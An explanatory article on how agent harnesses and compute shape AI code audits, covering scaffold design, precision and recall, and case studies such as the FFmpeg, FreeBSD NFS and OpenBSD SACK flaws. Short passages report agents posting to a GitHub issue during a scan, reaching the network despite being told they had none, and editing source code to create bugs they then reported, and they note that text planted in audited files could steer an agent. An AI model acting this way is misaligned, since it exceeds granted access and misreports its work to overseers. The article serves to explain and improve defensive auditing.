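# How agent harnesses and compute change what AI models find when they audit large codebases

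## What is the difference between asking a model to audit code and running it in a harness?

A code audit is a search through a program's source code for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider make the program do something its owners didn't intend, such as handing over data or running the outsider's commands. Since about 2024, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have taken on a growing share of that search. The simplest way to use one is a bare call, a single request that contains the code and a question about security flaws, with no tools or follow-up. The model can also run inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that chooses the code the model sees, supplies it with tools, repeats the queries, checks the answers and merges the results. Even when the model is the same, the harness affects how much of the code it sees and how many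 of its mistakes reach a human reader.

### Vulnerabilities and the older ways of finding them

In 2024, SQLite, a widely used database engine, had a vulnerability caused by an error in handling memory. A function stored data in an array of seven numbered slots and calculated which slot to use from a column number. SQLite uses −1 to mark one special column, but the function didn't account for this, so it calculated slot −2 and wrote to the memory just before the array. In the builds that Google Project Zero (2024) tested, that memory held part of an address the program was about to use, so an attacker could probably have exploited the error.

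A missing permission check, by contrast, doesn't cause a crash. Suppose a web shop displays invoice 1041 at an address ending in 1041. A customer who changes the ending to 1042 gets somebody else's invoice, because the code checks that the visitor has logged in but not whose invoice it is. Every line still works as its programmer intended.

Before language models, the thorough way to find either flaw was to have an expert read the code. Lair (2026), in *From AI Agents to RCE*, describes the job at the security firm Quarkslab as reading thousands of lines to find the few that matter, such as a length field that the program validates in one place but not another. Static analysis tools automate part of the reading by searching the source code, without running it, for patterns that tend to go with flaws, but patterns alone give crude results. *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large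 Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the buffer overflow, a write past the end of an array. A tool that flags every call to C's string-copying function will mostly flag harmless ones, because the danger depends on what the program is holding in memory at that moment.

Fuzzing tests the running program instead. A fuzzer feeds the program millions of generated inputs and watches for a crash. Testers usually turn on a sanitizer, a build option that makes the program stop and report when it misuses memory. The crash acts as an oracle, a mechanical test of whether a suspected flaw is real, and the input that caused it is a proof of concept. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, think this is a large part of why fuzzing became so much more widely used than static analysis.

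But a fuzzer can find a flaw only if it reaches the code and the code crashes. The invoice flaw doesn't cause a crash. Code behind a complicated login is hard to reach. Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) describes how the security company fuzzed ksmbd, the Linux kernel's built-in file-sharing server, and found it impractical to support the Kerberos login method. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a serious flaw in the Kerberos login path that Heelan, a security researcher, had found by reading the code.

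### Why one request is not enough

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces a few characters long, and each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Heelan gave a model about 3,300 lines of code, which came to about 27,000 tokens, or roughly eight per line. At that rate, a million lines would be about eight million tokens, and large projects have several million lines.

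A larger context window solves only part of the problem, because models also get worse at finding things as the input grows. Heelan gave both reasons for not giving the model a whole repository, and the experiment supported the second. OpenAI's o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 of 100 runs on the 27,000 tokens, but in only 1 of 100 when the same code was part of a 100,000-token input. The test covered one flaw and a 2025 model, so the exact drop means little today. Context limits were still a problem in June 2026, when *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, 2026) listed working around them among the things Cloudflare's harness has to do.

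With a bare call, the model only reads the code it is given, and a person does the rest of the audit. For example, an imaginary project might have 1,000 files of 300 lines each, about 2.4 million tokens in all. The person pastes in the file that handles uploads, and the model answers that a function may copy an overlong file name into a small buffer. Whether that is true depends on whether another file checks the length first. The model has not seen that other file, so the person has to check. To cover the project, the person repeats this for the remaining 999 files, then works out which answers describe the same mistake.

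A harness takes over the rest, and it has four jobs.

The first is selecting code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) uses DeepSec for its experiments, an open-source harness that starts with fast pattern matching to pick out the files most likely to contain a flaw. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) uses two conventional static scanners for the same step. Static analysis is too crude to determine whether code is flawed, but it takes little compute, and mistakes matter less when it only suggests where to look. In the imaginary project, this step might cut 1,000 files to 150. A harness may also supply a call graph, a map of which functions call which, to help determine whether outside input can reach a piece of code.

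The model then searches the code, usually as an agent working in a loop. It opens the upload file, looks up the functions that call it, reads those, perhaps runs the program on a test input, and uses each result to choose the next step. It can now reach the missing length check in another file with one tool call. A run is one complete attempt at an assigned piece of the audit, and harnesses often make several on the same code because the answers vary. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), an industry body, advises developers to keep going until repeated runs stop finding anything useful. It also says that a short prompt with a hint about where to look can work surprisingly well, so a bare call is a reasonable place to start.

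A run produces candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed. Checking them is the third job, and OpenSSF recommends a separate step for it because an agent that searches and checks at the same time often reasons its way into dismissing real vulnerabilities. Harnesses differ most in this step. *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses*, a survey by the scanner vendor Semgrep, shows that some only reason about the code while others compile and run it, and that many use a second agent to try to disprove what the first one reported. A sanitizer crash can confirm the upload candidate. For the invoice flaw, the harness needs a script that logs in as one customer and fetches another's invoice, or an expert has to judge. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding when a test, an expert reviewer or the software's maintainer shows it to be real. These kinds of confirmation are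 not equally strong, so it matters which one was used. Triage, which means sorting candidates into real, false and unimportant, covers this step and the ranking that follows.

The last stage merges findings that share a root cause. One run may report an overflow in the upload handler and another an unchecked size in the parser, when a single missing length check causes both. Galea Curmi and Wilde had to add this stage to DeepSec because different models described the same defect in different words. Checking and merging can greatly reduce the number of findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which both sell AI coding tools, turned thousands of raw findings into 99 reports for six open-source projects.

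### Counting what an audit finds

Three figures describe the result. Precision is the share of reported candidates that are real. Recall is the share of the real flaws in the code that somebody reported. The false-report rate is the share of reports that turn out wrong, and some studies add those that nobody could resolve. Suppose the organisers of a test have planted 50 flaws in the 1,000-file project, which has no others, and count each root cause once:

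| Invented counts | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 120 | 32 |
| Real | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | 87 | 5 |
| Unresolved | 3 | 3 |
| Precision | 30/120 = 25% | 24/32 = 75% |
| Recall | 30/50 = 60% | 24/50 = 48% |
| False-report rate | 90/120 = 75% | 8/32 = 25% |

The checking step rejected 82 wrong candidates and 6 real ones, which tripled precision but lowered recall, so judging the step requires both figures. Excluding the three unresolved cases lowers the final false-report rate from 25% to 17%.

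Calculating recall requires the total number of real flaws, here 50, and nobody knows that total for real software. The classical false-positive rate has a similar problem because it divides by the number of harmless places in the code. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore report a false-report rate, which counts against the model any candidate that is unresolved or whose proof was blocked.

Published sources name these figures inconsistently. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep ran two general coding agents on 11 open-source Python applications and had its own researchers review the reports. It gives "true positive rates" of 14% for Claude Code and 18% for Codex. That term normally means recall, but Semgrep's figures are precision. This means that 14% of Claude Code's reports described real flaws, while the share of the applications'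 flaws that it missed is unknown.

### The early experiments, 2024 and 2025

The models in these experiments and their scores are long out of date, but the designs are worth knowing because harnesses still use them.

In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand published Naptime, a harness with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check for crashes. They tested it on small C++ programs from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark by Meta. Meta's own test used an especially strict bare call, in which the model got a source file and had to return the input that triggers the bug at once, without writing out any reasoning. On the buffer-overflow tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 with one such call and 0.20 with the best of twenty. Inside Naptime it scored 0.71 on a single try and 1.00 with ten. Some of that gain must come from letting the model reason, but the comparison doesn't show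 how much. The gap was smaller on a second set of tasks, after the researchers had removed an accidental easy crash and added a sanitizer for the bare calls as well. With twenty tries, the model scored 0.32 with bare calls and 0.55 inside Naptime.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored only 0.01 on the overflow tasks with a single try in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models struggled to chain the tool calls together. But adding one sentence to the prompt, explaining that the task was to find and use a vulnerability, raised Flash's score with twenty tries from 0.26 to 0.72, so part of its trouble was that the original prompt hadn't made the task clear. These tasks also always contained a bug, whereas Glazunov and Brand said that a large part of real security research is finding the right place to look.

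Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and in October 2024 it found the SQLite flaw. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. In the successful run, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent's first test failed because the build lacked a module. The agent searched the source for a substitute, wrote a new database query that used it, and triggered a crash slightly different from the one it was looking for. A single call to the model without a harness would have ended at the first wrong guess. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before any official release contained it. The team then failed to find it again with 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing, though they admitted that their fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries and thought one built for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent. AI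 can also be combined with fuzzing. In November 2024, Google (2024) described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that was found by fuzzing with AI-written test code.

In May 2025, Heelan ran an experiment that called o3 repeatedly without a harness in the usual sense. The Kerberos flaw is a use-after-free, in which the server releases the memory that holds a user's record and can then be made to go on using it. For 100 runs, Heelan counted 8 that found the flaw, 66 that reported no bug and 28 false reports, which add up to 102, a small discrepancy the post doesn't explain. About 22% of the bug reports were therefore correct. If runs are independent, an 8% chance per run means nine runs are needed for better-than-even odds of finding the flaw, and a 1% chance, as on the larger input, means about 69. The larger input also produced a report of a similar flaw in the logoff code that Heelan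 had not known about. That flaw received a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, and was fixed. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. Heelan seems to have done much of the work of a harness, choosing the code by a rule a program could follow, scripting the hundred repeats and reading through the output by hand.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, seven teams built systems that found and patched flaws in real C and Java projects without human intervention. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, calls the August 2025 final the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis to date. The organisers had planted the flaws, so recall could be measured against a known total, which is rarely possible. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems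 found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year before, and patched 43. The 86% combines the results of all seven systems, so it is not the recall of any single one. The systems also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which still uses an earlier total of 70 planted flaws, puts the spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on 1.9 million model queries and the rest, more than three-quarters, on ordinary computing.

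The finalists then turned to real software, where they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. AI bug reports in general had also improved by then. According to the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), projects could expect mostly "slop" from such reports in 2025, but in 2026 each one probably describes a real bug, though often with the wrong severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. That same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that searched for flaws inside its own harness. Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, on behalf of AISLE, a company that sells such systems, that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis once someone had isolated the relevant code for them.

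## How does an audit harness work, step by step?

The harness that Anthropic used in April 2026 has few parts, so it is a good example to follow step by step. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they ran the company's model inside it on open-source projects. One of the flaws the model found was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to decode files.

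### One file in Anthropic's harness

The flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for the H.264 video format. Each frame of an H.264 video consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. A table entry can hold numbers up to 65,535, and the decoder uses that maximum to mark blocks that don't belong to a slice yet. The slice counter can go higher, but real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. The decoder numbers slices from zero, so if somebody builds a frame with 65,536 of them, the last one is number 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as part of that slice and writes outside its own memory. The vulnerability had existed since 2010, and neither fuzzers nor human reviewers had found it.

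The harness first starts a container, a closed-off environment that holds the source code and a working copy of the program but has no internet connection. The agent needs the working copy to test its ideas, and blocking internet access keeps it from affecting anyone outside. Anthropic's guide *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) mentions an agent that replied to a GitHub issue during a scan. In another case, operators wrongly told a model that it had no network access, and it discovered that it could download from GitHub. The code under audit can also be a hazard. Google's *Mantis Skills*, the documentation of an open-source harness, warns that if an agent rewrites the harness's own instructions, text planted in a file could trick it into ignoring a whole class of vulnerability.

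Next, the model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that can't contain a vulnerability, for example because it only defines constants, gets a 1. A file rated 5 might parse raw data from the internet or handle logins. The H.264 decoder parses data that strangers supply, so it would rank near the top. Agents start on the highest-rated files and work down the list. If the money runs out, the files left over are the lowest-rated ones, though a file rated too low by mistake may never be audited.

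Each agent gets one file to focus on and a prompt of about a paragraph that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability in the program. Copies of the same model with the same prompt tend to find the same bugs, so Carlini and colleagues assign them different files to avoid getting the same bug hundreds of times. Assigning different files also lets many agents work at once. Each agent can still read other files, because the container holds the whole project. For example, an agent that starts on the slice table can open whichever file sets the slice counter.

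The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a possible bug and runs the program to test it. For FFmpeg, the hypothesis would be that a slice number can collide with the value that marks an empty block. The test would be a video with 65,536 slices in one frame, played through a copy of FFmpeg built with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. If the program crashes, the agent has its proof of concept. If it doesn't, the agent can add debugging output, check how the slice counter changed, and revise the hypothesis or drop it. The run ends with either a statement that there is no bug or a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the bug.

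Finally, a new agent with the same model receives the report and has to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". For a memory error, the crash already shows that the bug is real, so this step mainly removes valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. People then triage the results, and professional reviewers validate the most severe bugs before Anthropic tells the maintainers. Severity is still a matter of judgement. For example, Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and they think a working attack would be hard to build.

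This design relies heavily on the sanitizer, and the team says it concentrates on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Much of what other harnesses add is for flaws that cause no crash, like the one in the invoice example, or for companies with a hundred codebases to audit.

### A generic harness in pseudocode

Most harnesses rearrange the same steps. In this sketch, the names in capitals are settings that the operator has to choose:

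```
notes = describe(code)                   # purpose, entry points, who is trusted
queue = rank(split(code, UNIT), notes)   # UNIT: file, function, group of files,

#       or area x class of attack

while queue has items and search_cost < SEARCH_BUDGET:
    item = most promising item in queue
    repeat RUNS_PER_ITEM times:
        result = search(item, notes, SEARCH_MODEL, TOOLS, CONTEXT_LIMIT)
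        if result is an error:
            put item back in queue
        else:
            save result.candidates to disk

for candidate in saved candidates:       # verdict: real, false or unresolved
    candidate.verdict = check(candidate, code, CHECK_MODEL, PROOF_NEEDED)

groups = merge(candidates not judged false, SAME_CAUSE_RULE)
send groups to HUMAN_REVIEWERS, most severe first

if STOP_RULE is not met: start another pass
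```

The code that saves results and catches errors affects how many flaws an audit finds. Jones explains that Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, began with about 450 lines of written instructions that ran in a single agent session. After about an hour, the context window filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had already found. If the session crashed, all the work was lost. The later harness writes every stage's results to a database, so a crash loses only the task in progress. A failed search can also look like one that found nothing, because an error from the model's provider can arrive as ordinary text in a response marked as successful. Cloudflare's harness therefore inspects the response text and reruns any search that ends with no findings.

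The operator also has to decide where to use the expensive models. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) reports that Google recommends running Mantis with cheap models for quick classification, which includes the search stage, and for grouping similar reports. It recommends stronger models for writing proofs of concept and patches. At launch, by contrast, DeepSec used two of the strongest models then on sale for its investigations, set to high reasoning effort. These choices reflect different ideas of what the search is for. If a later stage will test everything the search reports, a cheap model can be wrong often, as long as it doesn't miss too much.

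Anthropic suggests repeating the loop on a new codebase until the number of new findings is low enough for the operator's risk tolerance. It doesn't expect that number to reach zero, because the model's answers vary and a large codebase has many obscure flaws. Cloudflare limits the number of tasks per repository. Copes, in *How to scan your code for security issues with DeepSec*, limits the cost of the first run.

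### Choosing and dividing the code

DeepSec, the harness in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiments, uses pattern matching where Anthropic's harness asks a model for a ranking. *Introducing deepsec*, by Vercel, the hosting company that wrote the harness, describes three main stages. The scan stage searches every file for text patterns associated with security-sensitive code. In the investigate stage, agents examine the files that matched, trace where data comes from and look for protections that would make a suspected flaw harmless. In the revalidate stage, agents run again to remove false findings and correct the severity of the rest. Two smaller steps then identify who should fix each problem, based on the version history, and turn the findings into tickets.

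The scan makes no model calls, so it can cover a very large codebase at almost no cost, but a file that matches no pattern never reaches an agent. Semgrep counts 198 built-in patterns, and operators can add their own. Vercel did this after DeepSec found subtle gaps in the conditions for access to the company's own code. Vercel recommends having a coding agent write new patterns from the results of a first scan. That should help find more flaws of the kinds the first scan found, but probably not kinds it missed entirely.

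Both of these methods assign single files, but a web application usually spreads one feature over several. Shopify's *Building an agentic harness that outlasts the model* describes an agent that sorts the files into partitions by feature or purpose and adds the shared files that each feature depends on. One search agent then works on each partition. In the invoice example, the code that handles the web address, the code that loads the invoice and the code that checks permissions would probably end up in the same partition, so one agent could see all three and notice that the permission check is never called.

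Cloudflare's harness divides the work by class of attack as well as by area of code. One agent looks only for injection flaws, in which the program runs an outsider's input as a command, another looks only for memory corruption, and so on through about ten built-in classes. The agents that first survey a repository can create more classes to suit it. If an agent finds something suspicious outside its own class, it starts a sibling agent to investigate and continues its own search. A stage called Gapfill creates new tasks for combinations of area and class that have had little attention. The drawback is that a codebase with 20 areas and 10 classes would need up to 200 searches instead of 20, and different agents would read much of the same code.

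GitHub Security Lab's harness further narrows what the model looks for before it examines the code closely. The harness runs taskflows, which are files that list a series of tasks for a model, and passes results from one task to the next through a database. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a single large prompt worked less well because models skipped steps. The first tasks divide a repository into components, list the places where each takes in outside data, and record what an ordinary user may do. Another task suggests which kinds of vulnerability each component is likely to have. A task with a fresh context then audits the code for each suggestion. The model sometimes began auditing during the suggestion task, so the team added an instruction not to.

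The suggestions therefore serve the same purpose as alerts from a crude static scanner but, unlike those alerts, they can include flaws without a recognisable pattern, such as an operation that checks for a weaker permission than it should.

Google's Mantis is made for repositories too large to read in full. Its agents summarise each file, then each directory, and finally the whole repository. Betz and Shah (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, say this reduces the number of tokens by more than 85%. An agent called the strategist reads the summaries along with a description of likely threats and a map of dependencies, and writes a prioritised list of investigations. Research agents then open the original source files. The danger is that a summary leaves out an important line of code and the strategist never assigns an agent to check it. The open-source version consists of more than 15 skills,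 which are sets of instructions for a coding agent. The first skill, which is optional, searches the project's history for past vulnerabilities. Google runs a fuller version internally.

Mozilla's team picks which files and functions to audit using both human judgement and automated signals, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Vo (2026) reports that the team also uses a language model to help judge which code deserves attention. Mozilla built the harness on the systems it already used for fuzzing. It runs many temporary virtual machines in parallel, each of which looks for bugs in one file and writes its findings to shared storage. The team also wants to scan each code change as it arrives, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning by file.

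Shopify's harness already does this. After a full scan, it checks only what has changed since the last scan and updates the saved partitions and notes to match.

### What the agent can see beyond its own piece

An agent that has the right piece of code may still need facts from elsewhere. The smallest unit of context in use is a single function. Semgrep describes a Cisco tool that gives a model function-level context to judge an alert. This takes little compute, but it leaves out any check made elsewhere, as in the upload example. A whole file includes some of those checks, and tools for searching the rest of the project let the agent find more.

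A call graph also helps, and Cloudflare applies the same idea across repositories. When its harness finds a flaw in a shared library, a Tracer agent follows the dependencies to the programs that use the library and starts new searches there. This requires an index of names across all the repositories, and Jones advises anyone building a harness to leave it out until they have more than one important repository.

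Most of these designs begin by writing notes on the codebase, because code alone often doesn't show who is supposed to be able to do what. GitHub gives the example of a command-line tool meant to run whatever script the user supplies. If a user can inject a command into it, that may be a bug, but the user could have run the command anyway. In a web service, the same code could be a serious vulnerability. At Cloudflare, three agents survey the repository and write a description of its architecture for the other agents. At Shopify, the notes cover data models, interfaces and the usual ways of checking permissions.

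Anthropic recommends writing down what the owners trust, such as configuration files or logged-in clients. A model drafts these notes from the code, the documents and past vulnerabilities, then interviews someone who knows the system. One security chief told Anthropic that the model has "good context of the code, but not good context of us". The notes can also supply ideas for the search. One team turned hundreds of old security fixes into short descriptions and had the model check whether each fix was complete and whether the same mistake remained elsewhere. Big Sleep similarly searched for variants of recent SQLite changes.

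All this material shares the context window. Jones reports that Cloudflare keeps each agent below 25% of the window, because the model starts to make things up as the window fills. Shopify's rule is looser. It aims for partitions of 20–30%, but that counts only the code an agent starts with and leaves the rest of the window for whatever the agent looks up along the way.

The choice of tools is less settled. Anthropic suggests giving agents static scanners and fuzzers if the security team already uses them. Cloudflare connected Semgrep's scanner to its harness, but the agents never used it in a month of runs. Instead, they read the code and ran it. Jones says the largest improvement in quality came from a sandbox where the agents could build small programs and crash them. The tool they used most was a wish list where they could request things they lacked, such as a virtual machine with a particular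 operating system. Once a person supplies the item, the harness repeats the task. These results don't conflict with DeepSec's use of pattern matching, because DeepSec runs the patterns before any agent starts rather than leaving the choice to the agent.

### How much to tell the model

Detailed instructions can make a model's search less effective. Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, interviews Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub. Stöckli says that earlier models needed more prompting for the same task, but that too much prompting can now limit the model's creativity. His team tests prompts against each other and discards any added instruction that brings no visible benefit. Anthropic likewise reports that models found fewer novel bugs when given long checklists. It recommends telling the model why the scan is happening and what a worthwhile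 finding looks like, then letting it choose the method. Both accounts are based on experience and give no figures for the size of the effect.

A prompt can name the type of vulnerability to look for without dictating how to search, and the harmful instructions seem to be mainly those about method. Shopify's team started with general-purpose agents and found them the least effective approach. Without a specific type of vulnerability to look for, models often filled their context windows with partly explored ideas, then stopped or had to condense their notes before they reached the real flaw. Anthropic also suggests asking for a specific class of vulnerability.

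GitHub is strict when it asks the model to judge a suspected flaw. Its audit prompt requires a realistic attack, with the files and line numbers involved, and allows the model to conclude that there is no problem. Mozilla's basic prompt instead tells the model that there is a bug in this part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. On its own, that wording would encourage the model to invent a bug, but Mozilla can use it because an invented bug won't crash Firefox. GitHub's taskflows, as published, have the model judge a suggestion by reading source code, so GitHub depends more on the prompt's wording to prevent invented bugs.

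### Checking the candidates

The designs also differ in who or what checks a candidate, and in how much evidence it needs:

| Harness | Who or what checks | Runs the code? | What a candidate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | New agent, same model | Yes | A proof of concept, and a second agent's agreement that it matters |
| DeepSec | Second agent run | No | To survive another reading |
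| GitHub | Task with a fresh context, then a researcher | Only the researcher | A realistic attack, with files and lines |
| Shopify | Agent with a different model | Yes | A test within the application's own test suite |
| Cloudflare | Plain code, an agent that tries to disprove it, then a different model | Yes | A test that works on the unmodified code, and a proposed fix |
| Mantis | Filter rules, a critic agent, then a sandbox | Yes | To survive the rules and the critic; a working proof adds evidence |
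| Mozilla | The harness itself | Yes | A crash that the harness can reproduce |

Shopify's tests can confirm flaws like the one in the invoice example. The checking agent creates data for two separate customers and works through the public interface as much as possible. Acting as one customer, it must obtain something of value that belongs to the other. If it gets only an identification number or a yes-or-no answer, the harness lowers the finding's severity. The agent is not allowed to disable protections elsewhere in the application to make the test succeed.

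Cloudflare's rule about unmodified code has a similar purpose. Jones describes agents that edited the source to make their own attack work, then reported the bug they had created. Mozilla does allow some editing, so that the agent can simulate an important case in which an attacker has already taken over the restricted process where Firefox displays websites. The agent may change the code that runs in that process, but nothing outside it.

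Mantis has a review stage that uses rules to discard reports that are likely false. According to InfoQ, Google warns operators not to treat every low-risk finding as false, because a rule that is too broad will also remove real vulnerabilities. Google adds that failing to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove the report was wrong.

### Merging reports by root cause

A harness has to do at least some of the search before it merges duplicate reports, but the timing varies. Mantis merges before it checks the reports, so it doesn't check the same flaw several times. Shopify merges after checking, when it can use the test results. Merging early is riskier if two reports look alike but describe different flaws, because the harness might check only the false one and drop the real one with it.

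Comparing every pair of reports quickly becomes impractical. Cloudflare's shared system held 13,841 findings in June 2026, which makes about 96 million pairs. So ordinary code first indexes the findings by file, function, unusual words and the security boundary they cross, then draws up a short list of possible matches for each finding. An agent reads only the short list and checks whether one fix would resolve several reports. If a later scan finds the same bug, the system reopens the old record.

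Anthropic suggests first grouping reports in the same file and category whose line numbers are within ten of each other, then having a model judge whether the remaining reports share a cause. Two unrelated mistakes in the same function count as two flaws. A harness that produces patches can also check for duplicates by applying the patch for one report and seeing whether the proof of concept for another stops working.

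Missing permission checks are harder to count. Suppose the web shop fails to check who owns the invoices, orders and addresses it shows. Under Anthropic's rules, this is one flaw if the programmers forgot a single check that should cover the whole site, and three if each page needs its own fix. An outsider would see the same behaviour in both cases.

Harnesses also differ in what they count as a finding. Semgrep notes that DeepSec counts pattern matches that passed a second review, while a harness for C and C++ that Anthropic released counts reproducible crashes. Their totals are therefore not comparable.

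## How much depends on showing the model the right piece of code?

Audit harnesses do a lot of work to choose which code a model sees, and in April 2026 several companies disagreed in public about how much that work matters. They focused on two vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. AISLE replied to Anthropic with tests of small models on these two bugs. Two other companies that sell security products ran their own tests and got different results. None of the tests included the restricted Mythos Preview.

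### The two bugs

The FreeBSD bug is in the code behind NFS, a system that lets computers open files stored on a server. When a client sends a signed request, a function rebuilds part of the request in a 128-byte buffer to check the signature. Fixed fields fill the first 32 bytes, which leaves 96 for the client's credential. The client chooses the credential's length, up to a 400-byte limit set elsewhere in the code. The function copies the credential without checking that it fits, so it can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. FreeBSD (2026) announced the fix on 26 March. It adds a check that the copy won't overflow (markj, 2026, *rpcsec_gss*).

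The OpenBSD bug is in the kernel's handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use. TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. With an option called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, the receiver can report separate ranges, and the sender keeps a list of the holes between them. OpenBSD deletes any hole that a newly reported range fills. If the report also reveals a new gap, OpenBSD attaches another hole to the last one on the list. But if the same report has just deleted the only hole, there is nothing to attach the new one to, so the kernel writes to an invalid address (a null pointer) and crashes.

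A malicious computer at the other end can cause that combination by choosing a start for the range that meets two seemingly contradictory conditions. To delete the hole, the range must start at or before it. To add a new hole, the range must start after the highest byte reported so far. Both tests can pass because the byte numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around to zero, and OpenBSD compares two of them by subtraction, which gives the wrong answer when they are about two billion apart. Genuine numbers are never that far apart, but the function checks only the end of the range, so it accepts such a start. In a comment beside the faulty line, a programmer had written that the pointer was not null. The patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds a check on the start of the range and another for the null pointer.

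Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD bug "relatively straightforward to explain" and the OpenBSD bug "quite subtle". A reader can spot the FreeBSD bug, a copy with no length check, by reading about 60 lines of code. To spot the OpenBSD bug, a reader has to connect a missing check, a wraparound and an empty list, each of which is normally harmless.

### The function alone, with hints

For AISLE's test, Fort gave eight models the vulnerable FreeBSD function in a bare call. Fort explained in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming packet. All eight models found the overflow. GPT-OSS-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) for each token, and it correctly calculated that the copy could overflow by 304 bytes.

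The same eight models then got the OpenBSD function, with a hint to consider wraparound. Fort graded these answers and gave partial credit. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole bug. DeepSeek R1 identified that the pointer could be null but dismissed the wraparound despite the hint. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD bug as critical, concluded that the OpenBSD code was robust.

After Fort published these results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the fix. Fort then tested the vulnerable and patched versions, with three runs of each for most models:

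| Model | FreeBSD bug, first test | OpenBSD grade | Patched FreeBSD function judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Found | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | Found | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Found | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Found | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Found | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Found | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | F | 2 of 3 |

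The six models with three runs each wrongly reported a bug in 12 of 18 runs on the patched function. Their most common argument was that a negative length could get past the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a type that can't be negative. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b each reported a vulnerability in all six of their runs, whether or not the code was patched. Their first answers had described the real overflow correctly, but a reviewer couldn't have used their verdicts to decide which code to fix.

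A patched function is an unusually hard test because it differs from the vulnerable one by a single check. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is, using a model with about 4 billion parameters that rates functions instead of writing about them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.73 at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones, but only 0.56 at telling vulnerable functions from their own patched versions. AISLE's models would therefore probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on the patched function. Even so, a model that wrongly flagged one harmless function in a hundred would produce 1,000 false reports on a project with 100,000 of them.

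### The whole file or the function

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test without AISLE's hints. The researchers asked five models to find the vulnerability, giving each model eight tries with the whole file and eight with only the function that contained it. In the OpenBSD file, that function takes up just 179 of 4,461 lines, according to David and Gervais's *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026).

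For a full score, a model had to name the right function as its main finding and give the whole explanation. In the tables below, "partial" means it named the right function and gave part of the explanation. "Secondary" means it mentioned the function but led with a different bug. Some of Semgrep's totals don't add up to eight, so the tables use its run-by-run results.

| FreeBSD bug | Whole file | Function alone |
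|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 secondary, 1 missed | 8 partial |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 partial, 6 missed | 8 partial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 missed | 8 right function only |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 missed, 3 empty | 3 partial, 1 right function only, 1 other bug, 3 empty |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 secondary, 7 missed | 6 partial, 1 right function only, 1 empty |

| OpenBSD bug | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
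| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 missed | 1 full, 7 partial |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 secondary, 6 missed | 8 partial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 missed, 1 empty | 8 missed |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 secondary, 5 missed, 2 empty | 2 full, 6 partial |
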